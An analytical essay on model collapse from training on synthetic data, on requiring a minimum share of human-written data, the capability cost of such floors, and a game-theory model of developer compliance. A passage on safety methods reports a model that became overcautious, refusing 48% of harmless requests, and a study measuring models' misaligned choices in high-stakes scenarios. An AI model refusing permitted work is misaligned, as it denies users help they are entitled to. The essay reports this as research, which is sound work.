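Extra training alone doesn't explain why models get worse when they train on their own output. *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (2026) compared models trained on their own output with matched models that kept training on real text. After five generations, perplexity was higher in the first group, by a factor of 2.13 for a model with 160 million parameters and 1.46 for one with 2 billion.

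### Keeping the original data

These experiments mostly discard the old data each time, which no sensible developer would do. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues compared this with keeping all the data. They trained language models with 9 to 125 million parameters on a collection of simple children's stories, had each model write a new collection of the same size, and either replaced the old stories with the new ones or added the new ones to them. Loss on the original kind of story rose when they replaced the old stories, but stayed level or fell when they kept them.

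They also worked out why in a simplified case, where each model fits a linear equation to data generated by the previous one. If new data replace the old, each generation adds the same amount of random error, so the total grows without limit. If the data accumulate, generation *i* adds error in proportion to 1/*i*², and the sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + ... never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64. If a developer discards the original data but generates a larger synthetic set each time, the total error is proportional to the sum of 1/*i*, which grows slowly but without limit.

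Models can avoid collapse even when the original data becomes a small share of the total. By the fifth model, the first set of stories is a fifth of the data, and the fraction keeps shrinking. *When Models Don't Collapse* (2025) proves that, under standard assumptions, a common way of fitting models can avoid collapse even as the share of real data approaches zero. It also constructs artificial cases that break those assumptions, where collapse can happen arbitrarily fast.

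GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the children's stories, so the "real" data in the language experiment was itself synthetic. This makes it harder to use the result to defend a floor for human data. The experiment shows the value of keeping the original data, but it doesn't test whether human authorship matters.

Gerstgrasser and colleagues found that image models still got slowly worse when the data accumulated, and stopped generating minor details such as glasses. Whether this counts as collapse depends partly on the definition. *Position* (2025) shows that replacing the data in the linear example causes collapse if the word means error that grows without limit, but not if it means variety that shrinks to nothing.

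Filtering can undo the protection that accumulating data provides. In *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (2026), researchers kept only the samples closest to a chosen target, and variety collapsed even though they let the data accumulate. Developers filter synthetic text heavily, so this case may be closer to real practice than unfiltered accumulation. A filter that prefers typical-looking text removes the same rare material that sampling tends to lose, while one that checks correctness brings in information the model doesn't have.

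### How much human data prevents collapse?

*Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (Le, 2026) reports the most useful recent measurements. Each generation trained on a fixed amount of text, part of it newly drawn from human sources and the rest written by the previous model. One set of runs trained a trigram model, which predicts each word from the two before it, on Darwin's *On the Origin of Species* for 12 generations. Another fine-tuned OPT-125m for 10 generations. The table gives the share of rare words (those outside the 1,000 most common) still in the training text compared with the start.

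| Human text in each generation | Trigram model: rare words left | Trigram model: perplexity compared with start | OPT-125m: rare words left | OPT-125m: perplexity (47 at start) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20% | 7.7 times | 59% | 102 |
| 10% | 49% | 2.8 times | 69% | 68 |
| 30% | 75% | 1.6 times | 81% | 56 |
| 50% | 86% | 1.3 times | 89% | 52 |
| All past data kept | 100% | 1.3 times | – | – |

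Any steady supply of human text stopped the decline, and the first 10% helped the most. No single threshold separates total failure from no loss. A developer who cares about rare knowledge would keep gaining from additional human text well past 30%, but the gains would shrink.

Marchi, Silvestre and colleagues (2026) prove in *Preventing Model Collapse* that a high enough ratio of human to synthetic data guarantees stability, and they conclude that the necessary ratio is higher than earlier work implied. But their formula gives a ratio that is sufficient for stability, which can be far above the minimum. For a model of a fair coin with no training error and ordinary random sampling, the formula requires just over 8 human examples for every synthetic one. Under the same equations, any steady supply of human data, however small, would bring that model back to the right odds.

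None of these percentages transfers directly to a frontier model, because the models tested are tiny and most of them learn from raw samples of their predecessor's output. A model that rewrites a human web page or checks its answers with a program also gets information from a source other than model output. *A Little Human Data Goes A Long Way* (Ashok and May, 2024) suggests that fully synthetic training is less risky when a model bases what it writes on varied human documents. The known mixes are also well within the range that worked in Le's runs, since people probably wrote at least half of Trinity Large's pretraining data. Pretraining would therefore probably already meet a floor meant only to prevent collapse.

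But counting the items in a rare category isn't enough to tell whether the category is safe from collapse. In *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration*, Zhang, Du and Luhan (2026) retrained small models on pictures of clothing and bags, with noise added to some of the synthetic data. After six rounds, a classifier still labelled more than a fifth of the output as bags, but the most typical bags had fallen to 57% of their original share.

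### New facts need new text

An archive can preserve old knowledge, but a model can't learn from it what has changed since. Le tested this with 2,000 invented people, each living in one of 50 cities, some of whom moved between model generations. The human text always gave each person's current city, while the text from the previous model often gave an old one.

With 30% human text and nobody moving, a series of models that each inherited the previous one's weights gave the correct city for 65% of people. When 40% of people moved each generation, the series gave the correct city for only 28% and an outdated one for 21%. A series trained entirely on new human text gave outdated answers at most 3% of the time. Inheriting weights helped while the facts stayed fixed, because each generation added to what earlier ones had learned, but it also preserved outdated answers.

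Developers therefore have a capability reason to keep buying or collecting recent human text. Requiring a minimum share of human data would not help with this problem if developers could meet the requirement with books from before 2022. Even recent text helps only if its writer found something out for themselves. In a theoretical model of how people use AI, Le assumes that people who ask an AI a question write down what it told them, so some human-written text carries the AI's mistakes back into training. He has not tested that part with real users.

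### The last few percent in fine-tuning

Collapse takes several generations, but human examples can matter even in a single round of training. Ashok and May studied fact verification, in which a model decides whether a passage supports a claim, and question answering, in which it answers a question from a passage. They used GPT-3.5 to write a synthetic example from each passage in eight datasets covering news, science, fiction and conversation, with three human examples in the prompt. Then they fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on training sets of constant size, replacing more and more of the human examples with synthetic ones.

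Replacing up to 90% of the human examples with synthetic ones usually reduced scores only slightly, but replacing the last 10% reduced them much more. With 5,000 training examples, a set that included 125 human examples (2.5%) reliably beat one that was entirely synthetic. The pattern held when other models were trained on the data and when GPT-4 or Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the synthetic examples.

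They also estimated how many extra synthetic examples would give the same improvement as 200 human ones.

| Dataset | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| WANLI (does one sentence follow from another?) | 17,671 | 16,905 |
| ROPES (reasoning about a passage) | 17,333 | 6,006 |
| FairyTaleQA (questions on children's stories) | 281,951 | 36,901 |
| FEVER (claims about Wikipedia articles) | 1,155 | 237 |

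On WANLI, each human example was worth about 88 synthetic ones, so a developer should be willing to pay up to about 88 times as much for it. Ashok and May's paper gives a price ratio of 73 but states it backwards. The largest estimates are unreliable because they come from extending a fitted curve far beyond the data, and Ashok and May warn against taking them literally. On FEVER, adding either kind of data soon stopped improving scores.

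Part of the benefit may come from learning the habits of a particular dataset, because the test questions came from the same human datasets as the human training examples. People tended to ask about the start of a passage, for instance, while GPT-3.5 spread its questions more widely. A model could pick up this habit from 125 examples and score higher without reading any better. Ashok and May checked this by testing models on datasets they had not trained on. More synthetic data still lowered scores, so human examples did teach something general, but the decline was steady and replacing the last few percent of human data had no special effect.

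WANLI also doesn't meet a strict definition of human data, because GPT-3 drafted its examples and paid workers then corrected and labelled them. The workers mostly added judgment about whether an example was right, which was evidently still very valuable.

A floor of a few percent would be harmless for tasks like these, because a developer fine-tuning for them would want at least that share of human examples anyway. At a fixed number of examples, models trained only on human data scored higher than models trained only on synthetic data in every dataset, so even a high floor would not reduce capability unless human examples were too scarce or expensive to fill it.

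### Judging which answer is better

For tasks without a verifier, reinforcement learning often relies on a reward model, which learns from comparisons to predict which of two answers people would prefer. People or an AI judge can make these comparisons. *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (2026) defines bias as any difference between the AI's pattern of preferences and the human one. Collecting more AI labels doesn't remove this bias.

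Suppose people prefer the longer of two answers 50% of the time, and an AI judge prefers it 60% of the time. An estimate from 10,000 AI labels will be wrong by about 10 points. An estimate from 400 human labels has no such bias, but its typical error from chance is 2.5 points. The developer could instead have people judge 400 of the AI's 10,000 pairs, measure the average gap between the AI's labels and theirs, and subtract it from the AI's estimate. If people and the AI disagree on only 10% of pairs, always in the same direction, the typical error is about 1.6 points, the same as with 1,000 human labels.

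A mixture of human and AI labels can beat either kind used alone. The advantage depends on the AI judge agreeing with people most of the time. If the judge and people often disagree, in both directions, the AI labels add little and the developer is better off paying for more human ones.

*Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) describes a large-scale version of this division of labor. Human annotators use search tools and strong language models to produce verified labels, which then guide other models in labeling many more pairs. The developers evidently thought human judgment was worth paying for, but their choice is weaker evidence than a controlled comparison between the mixture and each kind of label alone.

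Humans contribute a tiny share of the tokens here, but they are a reward model's only source of truth about what people want. If an AI judge replaced all the human raters, the developer would be training towards the judge's preferences and would still need people to find out how far these had moved from human ones.

### Work that no program can check

One problem with model-generated writing is sameness. *The Jagged AI Frontier is a Data Frontier*, an undated essay on training data, describes a quick test in which Claude wrote four stories about a historic event and set three of them at the Lighthouse of Alexandria. Giving the model a Wikipedia article makes its writing more accurate, and giving it many different articles should make its subjects more varied, but this requires a supply of varied human writing.

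Synthetic data seems to be less useful for subjective tasks in general. Ashok and May cite Zhuoyan Li and colleagues (2023), who found that synthetic data was less useful for classifying text when the categories were more subjective. They also cite Bisbee and colleagues (2024), who found that language models were unreliable substitutes for people in political surveys. Both studies used older models, and newer ones may do better, but there is still no answer key for checking synthetic data about people's opinions.

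Medical text can be checked against facts, but it takes an expert to do it. In *AI-generated data contamination erodes pathological variability and diagnostic reliability*, He, Xiang and colleagues (2026) trained models to write medical records, then trained each new generation only on records from the previous one. Two physicians edited 100 hospital discharge summaries until they were acceptable. The physicians rewrote 57% of the text from the model trained on real summaries, 65% from the second generation, and an average of 88% from the third and fourth.

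Another model wrote reports on real chest X-rays, but each generation after the first learned only from the previous generation's reports. Even with real images, the share of reports that wrongly said there were no acute findings, despite a serious condition, rose from 13% to 40%. The study's details may be unreliable, since it reports both that detection of collapsed lungs fell from 82% to 30% and that it rose from 34% to 95%. Its setup is also harsher than any careful developer would use, with no human review and no real reports after the first generation.

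Adding real data helped, but 25% was not enough for radiology reports. A small text model trained on that mixture ended up with a vocabulary of 43 words, or 93 when the researchers filtered the synthetic reports for quality. Le got much better results with 10% human text, so the share of human data needed may differ greatly between kinds of writing.

He and colleagues also ran a comparison that doesn't depend on repeated copying, training one diagnostic model on 5,000 real X-rays and another on 5,000 synthetic ones. On AUROC, a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the model trained on synthetic images scored 0.13 lower for lung lesions and 0.08 lower for fractures. Adding 4,000 synthetic images to 1,000 real ones gave no consistent improvement. A developer building this system would choose real images on capability grounds alone. But a floor on human text would neither require nor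 protect real X-rays, because they are measurements rather than something a person wrote.

Experimental science has a similar problem. *The Jagged AI Frontier* argues that scientific papers report the outcome of research but leave out most of the failed experiments, changes of plan and arguments between colleagues. A model can invent a plausible laboratory notebook, but only an experiment can show whether its results are true. Software developers, by contrast, leave a public record of their process, with over a billion commits a year and discussions of bugs and proposed changes. The paper argues this point but does not measure it, and simulations may fill some of the gap. Much of the missing data would also come from instruments, with people deciding what to test and what a result means.

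### Tests and tasks instead of solutions

No well-sourced figure found for 2026 separates what AI developers pay for expert-written tasks, grading rubrics and feedback from their other spending on data. Such a figure should show where developers think people add the most, because a company that pays an expert when a model's answer costs almost nothing must expect something the model can't provide. *The Jagged AI Frontier* gives the older example of OpenAI, which spent heavily on human annotators for ChatGPT before other developers trained on ChatGPT's answers. Human data may therefore be worth much more to the first developer to teach a skill than to those who can copy the result.

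Leading developers also now seem to need people less for writing solutions and more for creating problems, tests and realistic practice environments. In medicine or law, the equivalent of a test is a rubric that lists what a good answer must contain and avoid. Another model can use it to grade thousands of attempts.

This work would barely show up in a token count. Suppose a doctor writes a difficult case in 500 tokens and a rubric in another 1,000, and a model makes 16 attempts of 5,000 tokens each. Only the grader sees the rubric, so the human share of the training text is 500 out of 80,500 tokens, or 0.6%, but every reward depends on the doctor's judgment. Adding 80,000 tokens of old forum posts would raise the human share to about 50%, but probably wouldn't make the model any better at medicine.

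A developer who wants the most capable model would therefore often pay for human judgment in post-training and still fall short of a minimum human share measured in tokens. A rule that counted tasks, rubrics or hours of expert work would fit existing incentives better. But developers could need people less over time. *The Jagged AI Frontier* notes that models can already write test cases for a software bug, which is usually easier than fixing the bug. In medicine, someone would first have to show that rubrics written by a model pick out the same good answers as those written by a doctor.

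## How much capability would a required human share cost?

Requiring at least 30% human data in pretraining would probably not reduce capability, and requiring 70% would probably reduce it only a little. Banning synthetic text altogether would reduce it much more, perhaps by a year or more of progress on the least favourable figures. In post-training, a smaller required share than in pretraining could reduce capability substantially, though no published experiment has tested mixtures of human and model-written solutions at that stage. These estimates all come from small models, so they are a better guide to where capability would be lost than to how much a leading developer would lose.

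### Floors of 30%, 70% and 100% in pretraining

Kang et al. and Niklaus et al. each tested enough mixes to roughly calculate T(h), the performance a developer loses under a floor *h*. The last column is in points, and the best average score was 16.8.

| Minimum human share | Kang and colleagues | Niklaus and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | No cost | No cost |
| 50% | No cost | 0.4 points |
| 70% | Little or no cost | 1.0 point |
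| 100% | 5 to 10 times the training | 3.0 points |

A 70% minimum for human data matches the best mix that Kang and colleagues found, which was 30% synthetic. If the true best share were 40% synthetic, the minimum would rule out that mix, but the capability loss would be small because performance changed so little around the peak.

In the study by Niklaus and colleagues, scores were level between 60% and 80% synthetic text, so a required human share starts to limit capability somewhere between 20% and 40%. Requiring 70% human text loses a third of the gain from synthetic text over DCLM, the best human collection in the study, and requiring all human text loses all of it.

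Under an all-human rule, the score would fall by 3.0 points if the developer switched to DCLM, and by 5.0 if it stayed with FineWeb-HQ, the human text in the mixes. The choice of human text may matter less if the required human share were below 100%. When Niklaus and colleagues mixed tutorials half and half with human text, the score was 14.3 whether that text was DCLM or FineWeb-HQ.

A better recipe can also make up for a floor. The best format in FinePhrase, tables, scored 17.2 when half the mix was human data, more than the 16.8 that the four formats averaged at their best share. A developer with no floor could use tables too, and would probably gain a little by using more of them. But the choice of format changed scores by more than a 50% floor did, so a developer with good methods and a moderate floor could easily beat a rival with no floor but worse methods.

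### From compute to delay

Benchmark points are hard to convert into time or money, but a multiple of compute is easier. If the compute available for the largest runs grows by a factor *g* each year, a developer that needs *k* times as much compute to reach the same performance has to wait *t* years, where g^t = k. So

delay in years = ln k / ln g

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI development, has estimated that training compute grows about fivefold a year. The last column shows the delay if growth slowed to threefold a year.

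| Compute needed for the same performance | Delay at fivefold growth | Delay at threefold growth |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 times | 3 weeks | 5 weeks |
| 2 times | 5 months | 8 months |
| 5 times | 12 months | 18 months |
| 10 times | 17 months | 25 months |

Based on the figures from Kang and colleagues, an all-human rule in pretraining would set a developer back by 1.0 to 1.4 years if compute grows fivefold each year. How much that matters depends on what its rivals do. The formula accounts only for growth in compute. If better methods also cut the compute needed for a given result by a factor of three each year, *g* would effectively be 15, and the delay would be 7 to 10 months.

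This is closer to the upper end of what a leading developer should expect than to the middle, mainly because the human text was an unfiltered web crawl. In the results of Niklaus and colleagues, training on better web pages raised the score at least as much as using a model five times larger, even though the weaker collection, FineWeb-HQ, was already filtered. Their model with 1.2 billion parameters scored 13.8 when trained on DCLM, while one with 6.2 billion parameters scored 13.4 when trained on FineWeb-HQ.

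The multiple also leaves out the compute used to write the synthetic text. As a rule of thumb, training takes about 6 arithmetic operations per parameter for each token, and writing takes about 2. Kang and colleagues used a generator with 7 billion parameters. If a 1-billion-parameter model trains on a mix that is one third synthetic, training on every three tokens takes 18 billion operations, and writing the synthetic one takes another 14 billion. Counting both would turn a five- to tenfold saving into roughly a three- to sixfold one, even before counting the compute needed to read the source pages. This correction matters only for small models. For a model with 100 billion parameters, training on the same three tokens takes 1,800 billion operations, and writing one of them adds less than 1%.

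Model size is the largest uncertainty and could raise or lower the estimate. Kang and colleagues say their results need checking on models with more than 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens, which would take well over a thousand times the compute of their largest run. They found that larger models benefited less from a high synthetic share, so a required human share would reduce capability less at the frontier. But their fitted curves also show error levelling off higher for web text than for the mixtures. If that holds, a model trained only on web text would not catch up, however long the delay.

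Some benchmark results also point to a high capability cost. In experiments by Niklaus and colleagues, a 0.5-billion-parameter model scored 14.3 when half its data was rewritten as tables, beating a model about 12 times larger (6.2 billion parameters) that was trained only on FineWeb-HQ. Both models were trained on just 21 billion tokens, far too few for the larger one, and the tables resemble some of the test questions. Even so, the result makes it hard to believe that an all-human rule would have a very small capability cost, though it doesn't show that human text wastes eleven twelfths of a developer's compute.

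### One floor for the whole run, or one for each stage

A developer can meet a floor on the human share of all training data without changing post-training. A run the size of Trinity Large has 17 trillion tokens of pretraining data. If people wrote 60% of those tokens, or 10.2 trillion, and models wrote all of a hypothetical 1 trillion tokens of post-training data, the human share of the total would be 10.2 / 18, or 57%. The run would meet a 50% floor with no human data in post-training, and the developer could expand post-training to 3.4 trillion model-written tokens and still meet it.

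Even a stricter pooled floor would mostly affect pretraining. To raise the total human share from 57% to 60%, the developer could replace 0.6 trillion synthetic pretraining tokens with web text, which would raise the human share of pretraining from 60% to about 64%. In Niklaus and colleagues' results, a change of that size lowers the score by 0.1 to 0.2 points.

A floor on each stage would remove this option. A 50% floor would still allow the pretraining mix in the example, but the developer would have to find human data for half of post-training, where model-written solutions have their clearest advantage.

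### A floor inside post-training

The only direct measurement comes from Du and colleagues. Their model solved 19.3% of competition problems after training on model-written traces and 5.5% after training on the best set of human solutions. In that experiment, requiring all the training data to be human would lower the score by 13.8 points, or over two thirds. If the rule counted human solutions edited by a model as human, the developer could reach 10.0%, and the drop would be 9.3 points.

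For a lower floor, the experiment gives only a rough range. Suppose a rule requires 60% of the 50 examples to be human, leaving 20 model traces. Training on 20 traces alone gave a score of 17.1%. If the 30 human solutions had no effect, the floor would lower the score by about 2 points. If they pulled the model's style back towards that of the human-trained model, the loss could be close to 13.8 points. The developer could try to limit the loss by training on the human solutions first and the model traces last, but no published experiment has tested this.

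A floor on training data also doesn't restrict what goes into a prompt. Du and colleagues put 20 model-written traces in the prompt of Qwen's instruction-tuned version of the same model. It scored 9.6% with no further training, well above the result from any unedited human set. That version might not comply with a strict floor, because its own training may have included synthetic data, but a developer could recover some of the lost performance through prompting.

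Replacing model-written data isn't the only way to comply. A developer could keep all of it and add human text until the share is high enough. A floor *h* requires h / (1 − h) human tokens for every synthetic one. If post-training made up a fraction *f* of the original compute, and each human token costs as much compute as a synthetic one, the whole run would need

k = 1 + f × h / (1 − h)

times as much compute. The delays below assume that growth is fivefold a year and that the added text neither helps nor harms the model.

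| Floor in post-training | Human tokens per synthetic token | Delay if post-training is 1/18 of compute | Delay if it is half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.11 | 1 day | 12 days |
| 30% | 0.43 | 5 days | 6 weeks |
| 50% | 1 | 12 days | 3 months |
| 70% | 2.33 | 4 weeks | 6 months |

The 1/18 fraction matches the example run, counted in tokens. The delays would be even shorter in reinforcement learning, because the model has to write its attempts before it can learn from them, whereas human text already exists. A 100% floor has no entry because adding text cannot satisfy it while any synthetic data remains.

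The compute for extra human text is manageable at moderate floors. The harder questions are whether the text damages the model and where the developer would get it. In experiments by Ren and colleagues, training on human solutions to algebra problems made Mistral-7B much worse at school mathematics. The assumption that the text is harmless may well be wrong, then, for the kind of data a post-training floor would require.

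### The price and supply of human text

Supervised fine-tuning sets can be small enough for people to write a share of them. In a set of 1 billion tokens, 10% is 100 million tokens, or about 75 million words, while 10% of 1 trillion tokens of post-training data is about 75 billion words.

*The Most Expensive Part of an LLM should be its Training Data* (2025) prices this text by estimating what it would cost to have people write an equally useful dataset from scratch, based on how fast an average person writes and what an hour of their time costs. The method ignores quality and is designed to give a low estimate. According to the paper, the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* cost about 400 times as much to create as the method would suggest.

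These illustrative rates assume that an ordinary writer produces 1,000 words an hour for $15, or 1.5 cents a word, and that an expert produces 500 words an hour for $100, or 20 cents a word.

| Human text to commission | Ordinary writers | Experts | Years of full-time expert work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75 million words | $1.1 million | $15 million | 75 |
| 75 billion words | $1.1 billion | $15 billion | 75,000 |

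A leading developer could pay for the first row without much trouble. The second would take 75,000 experts a year, and finding that many suitable people would probably be harder than paying them. The solutions that Du and colleagues collected averaged about 2,700 tokens in their first version. At that length, 75 million words is about 37,000 solutions, and 75 billion words is about 37 million.

People have already written most human text for other reasons, so a developer can collect it from the web or license it instead of commissioning it. The replacement cost applies only to text the developer can't find. The cost and benefit of a rule therefore depend heavily on which human text it counts. If any human text counts, a developer can meet a post-training floor with old web pages, at almost no cost and probably with almost no benefit. If the text has to be worked solutions or records of professional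 work, the developer will have to commission much of it.

For pretraining, enough human text exists for a run of Trinity Large's size. According to DatologyAI, that project had about 10 trillion tokens of curated web text. If at least 70% of the 17 trillion training tokens had to be human text, the run would need 11.9 trillion, or 1.2 passes over that collection. An all-human rule would require 1.7 passes. Training on the same text for up to four passes works nearly as well as training on fresh text, so a shortage would add little to the capability lost under either rule.

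The same percentage could become much harder to meet as runs grow. Developers commonly increase model size and data together, so that each grows with the square root of compute. If compute grows fivefold a year, after two years it is 25 times larger and the data is 5 times larger. A 17-trillion-token run would become an 85-trillion-token one, and a 70% floor would require about 60 trillion human tokens, or six passes over the same 10 trillion. Larger developers may hold several times as much text as Trinity's developer did, which would delay the problem for a few years.

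A developer that runs short of good human text could also relax its filters, but this would weaken the model. In the study by Niklaus and colleagues, a model trained on low-quality web pages scored 8.8, compared with 11.8 for one trained on high-quality pages. That 3-point drop is as large as the one caused by an all-human rule when good text is plentiful. Without a floor, the developer could rewrite the low-quality pages instead. A model trained on half high-quality text and half tutorials made from low-quality pages scored 13.0. A strict floor would count the low-quality originals towards the human share but not the better rewrites.

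### How the cost compares with other safety measures

Researchers have measured the alignment tax of several other methods, but usually as the capability lost after safety training, not the capability lost by restricting the choice of data. In the early case of InstructGPT, the pretraining-style text that limited the loss was nearly all written by humans. Human data therefore helped reduce an alignment tax before there was concern that requiring it might cause one.

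More recent reasoning models can lose far more capability. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned s1.1-32B, an open reasoning model, on 1,000 harmful questions paired with safe responses. They compared two datasets, SafeChain, which has long reasoning traces before each response, and DirectRefusal, which has a short, fixed thought followed by a refusal. Average accuracy on three reasoning tests fell from 63.4% to 56.3% with SafeChain and to 32.5% with DirectRefusal. The share of harmful questions the model answered harmfully fell from 60.4% to 30.8% with SafeChain and to 0.8% with DirectRefusal.

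Ten minutes of training on DirectRefusal, using eight processors, left the model less accurate than it had been before its reasoning training, when it averaged 40.8%. There were only 1,000 examples, so the damage came from how little they resembled reasoning. Huang and colleagues repeated the test on two other models, using graduate-level science questions (GPQA). Each cell gives accuracy first and harmful answers second, in per cent.

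| Model | Before safety training | After SafeChain | After DirectRefusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| s1.1-32B | 58.6 / 60.4 | 51.5 / 30.8 | 35.4 / 0.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 55.6 / 50.7 | 54.6 / 42.1 | 40.4 / 6.3 |
| LIMO-32B | 49.5 / 29.5 | 41.4 / 30.5 | 34.9 / 1.2 |

The DeepSeek model lost only 1 point with SafeChain. Huang and colleagues suggest this is because a DeepSeek model wrote the SafeChain traces, so they resembled text the student model had already learned. Their explanation fits the evidence that models learn most easily from text to which they already assign high probability. It also suggests that requiring a share of human data in post-training would reduce capability, because models assign human text lower probability. But Huang and colleagues trained only on safety data, at a single learning rate. A careful developer would mix in reasoning problems and would probably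 lose less capability.

Intervening in pretraining seems to reduce capability less. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on about 550 billion tokens. About 1% of the data consisted of added documents in which AI systems face high-stakes decisions and behave well. When the models had to choose between an aligned and a misaligned action, the rate of misaligned choices fell from 45% to 9%. On questions with no matching documents in the training data, it fell from 40% to 6%.

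After the same post-training, the ordinary model averaged 49% on seven capability tests, and the model with the added documents averaged 45%. Adding the documents only near the end of pretraining gave 47%. When they were present throughout, the score on PIQA, the test of physical common sense, fell from 66% to 55%, while the score for following instructions stayed at 62%. Tice and colleagues did not have the resources to repeat the runs, so some of the 2 to 4 point drop in the average may be due to chance.

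The added documents were synthetic, so a 100% human floor would forbid the method, though a 70% floor would leave plenty of room for it. An all-human rule would still allow developers to filter out most human writing about AI, but that lowered misaligned choices only to 31%, with an average capability score of 48%. An all-human rule could therefore make a model less safe as well as less capable, if it ruled out cheap synthetic data that improves behaviour.

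Better methods can shrink an alignment tax. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, trained models on safety and reasoning at the same time and corrected each update when the two conflicted. Let *a* be the direction in which the weights should move to improve safety, and *b* the direction that improves reasoning. If the two point partly in opposite directions, their inner product a·b is negative, and the method replaces *a* with

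a − (a·b / b·b) × b

For example, if a = (−2, 3) and b = (1, 0), the safety step would undo some reasoning ability. Here a·b = −2 and b·b = 1, so the corrected step is (0, 3). It keeps the part that improves safety and drops the part that works against reasoning. The guarantee holds only for very small steps, but the paper also gives a limit on the damage larger steps can do.

The average score on five tests of mathematics, coding and knowledge rose from 45.9 to 47.4 for a model with 1.5 billion parameters, fell from 65.5 to 64.8 for one with 7 billion, and rose from 73.4 to 73.8 for one with 14 billion. One of the tests, AIME, has only 30 problems, so one more correct answer on it raises the average by 0.7 points. STAR-1, an earlier safety method, lowered the 7-billion-parameter model's average by 4.0 points.

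The paper slightly overstates its result when it says its method effectively eliminates the tax. The 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 fell from 86.6% to 85.3% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and the paper reports no other general ability at this size. The 7-billion-parameter model also became overcautious, which users could notice even if benchmark scores did not fall. It refused 48% of harmless requests after safety training, up from 5%, and extra training on harmless requests reduced this only to 22%.

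A developer training under a human-data floor could try the same correction, removing the part of each update from human text that makes the model reason worse. The human tokens would still count towards the floor, and the model might lose much less capability. But the correction might also remove some of the human influence the floor was meant to preserve.

On these figures, a 70% human-data floor in pretraining is among the safety measures that reduce capability less, while a high floor in post-training could be among those that reduce it most. The numbers come from different tests and can't be added or compared exactly. More importantly, Huang, Tice and Sun all measured how much safer their models became, whereas a developer considering a human-data floor has some idea of the capability loss but no measurement of the safety benefit.

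### What is missing at the frontier

No published experiment has varied the human share in a model anywhere near the size of the leading ones. Raising that share might reduce capability less in large models than in small ones, because large models can learn more from messy text, or it might reduce capability more, because they can make better use of difficult synthetic problems. Researchers have also not measured how required human shares at different training stages interact. A model pretrained with a high required share might catch up in post-training, which would make the loss from pretraining mostly temporary. But it might also start reinforcement learning with a lower success rate on hard problems and therefore learn more slowly.

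Post-training research needs a simple experiment that trains the same model on datasets with 0%, 10%, 30%, 70% and 100% human data, using the same problems in each. Researchers would have to choose the training settings separately for each mixture. The experiment should also cover writing, medicine and law, where the case for human data is stronger.

A modest pretraining experiment would be affordable. Each run by Tice and colleagues took about 20,000 hours on an H100, a high-end processor. Four runs of that size, with human-data floors of 0%, 30%, 70% and 100%, would take about 80,000 hours, and researchers could then give all four models the same post-training. They would also need text verifiably written by people, which none of the experiments so far has used. The leading developers may already know part of the answer for their own models, since they probably choose their data mixes through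 trial runs, as the phi-4 team did.

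## Would competing developers accept the cost?

Developers would probably accept a floor that delays them by a few days or weeks, but they would probably not keep to one that delays them by several months unless it also bound their rivals. A simple game-theory model predicts this, and most of the safety pledges made since 2023 fit the prediction. The simplest version of the model does not explain why some developers also slowed down in 2026 when nothing forced them to.

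### A game between two developers

Two developers each decide whether to keep to a human-data floor. A developer that complies makes AI safer, which is worth *b* to each developer, but it loses capability worth *c*. If it complies alone, it also loses customers and investment worth *r*, and its rival gains the same amount. The table gives one developer's payoff, first in general and then for two sets of numbers.

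| What happens | Payoff | b = 2, c = 1, r = 3 | b = 2, c = 0.1, r = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both comply | 2b − c | 3 | 3.9 |
| It complies and its rival does not | b − c − r | −2 | 1.6 |
| It breaks the rule and its rival complies | b + r | 5 | 2.3 |
| Neither complies | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the rival complies, breaking the rule pays when b + r is greater than 2b − c. If the rival does not comply, breaking the rule pays when 0 is greater than b − c − r. Both conditions simplify to

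b < c + r

But if 2b > c, both developers do better when both comply than when neither does. If b < c + r as well, the game is a prisoner's dilemma, because each developer gains by breaking the rule whatever the other does.

With *b* = 2, *c* = 1 and *r* = 3, both developers break the rule and get 0, although each would get 3 if both complied. With *c* = 0.1 and *r* = 0.3, there is no dilemma because *b* is well above their sum of 0.4. Each developer then complies even if its rival doesn't, so nobody has to enforce the rule.

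A fine can remove the dilemma. If a regulator catches a rule-breaker with probability *q* and fines it *F*, complying pays when

qF > c + r − b

In the dilemma above, the right-hand side is 2. The fine must be more than 4 if the regulator catches half of all violations, and more than 20 if it catches a tenth. (How many it would catch depends on whether outsiders can measure a human share at all.)

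A floor that reduces capability only slightly can still fail if *b* is small, and nobody has measured *b*. If *c* is still 0.1 and *r* is still 0.3, but *b* is only 0.2, each developer gains by breaking the rule, even though both would be better off if both kept it. If *b* is below 0.05, the floor isn't worth having even with full compliance. Having more developers also weakens the incentive to comply, because each one contributes less of the total benefit. If full compliance is worth 4 to each developer, one of two equal developers contributes 2 of that, but one of twenty contributes only 0.2.

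### What the research on AI races adds

The best-known formal model of an AI race is *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman. As *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) restates it, each developer has a capability level and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. A developer's score is its capability minus its safety. The developer with the highest score wins, but if there is a disaster, every developer gets nothing.

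Suppose two developers have capabilities of 1.0 and 0.7, and each knows the other's. If the weaker one takes no precautions, it scores 0.7, so the stronger one can choose a safety level of just under 0.3 and still win. The closer the race, the lower this limit, and if the weaker developer's capability were 0.95, the leader would have to keep its safety level below 0.05. But in this model the winner takes the whole prize, which exaggerates the pressure to weaken a data floor. In a market with several large developers, one that finishes three weeks late loses some business but stays in the market.

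In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Askell, Brundage and Hadfield name five factors that make cooperation easier: high trust, shared upside, shared downside, low exposure and low advantage. A smaller *r* reduces both exposure, which is what a developer loses by cooperating alone, and advantage, which is what it gains by being the only one to defect.

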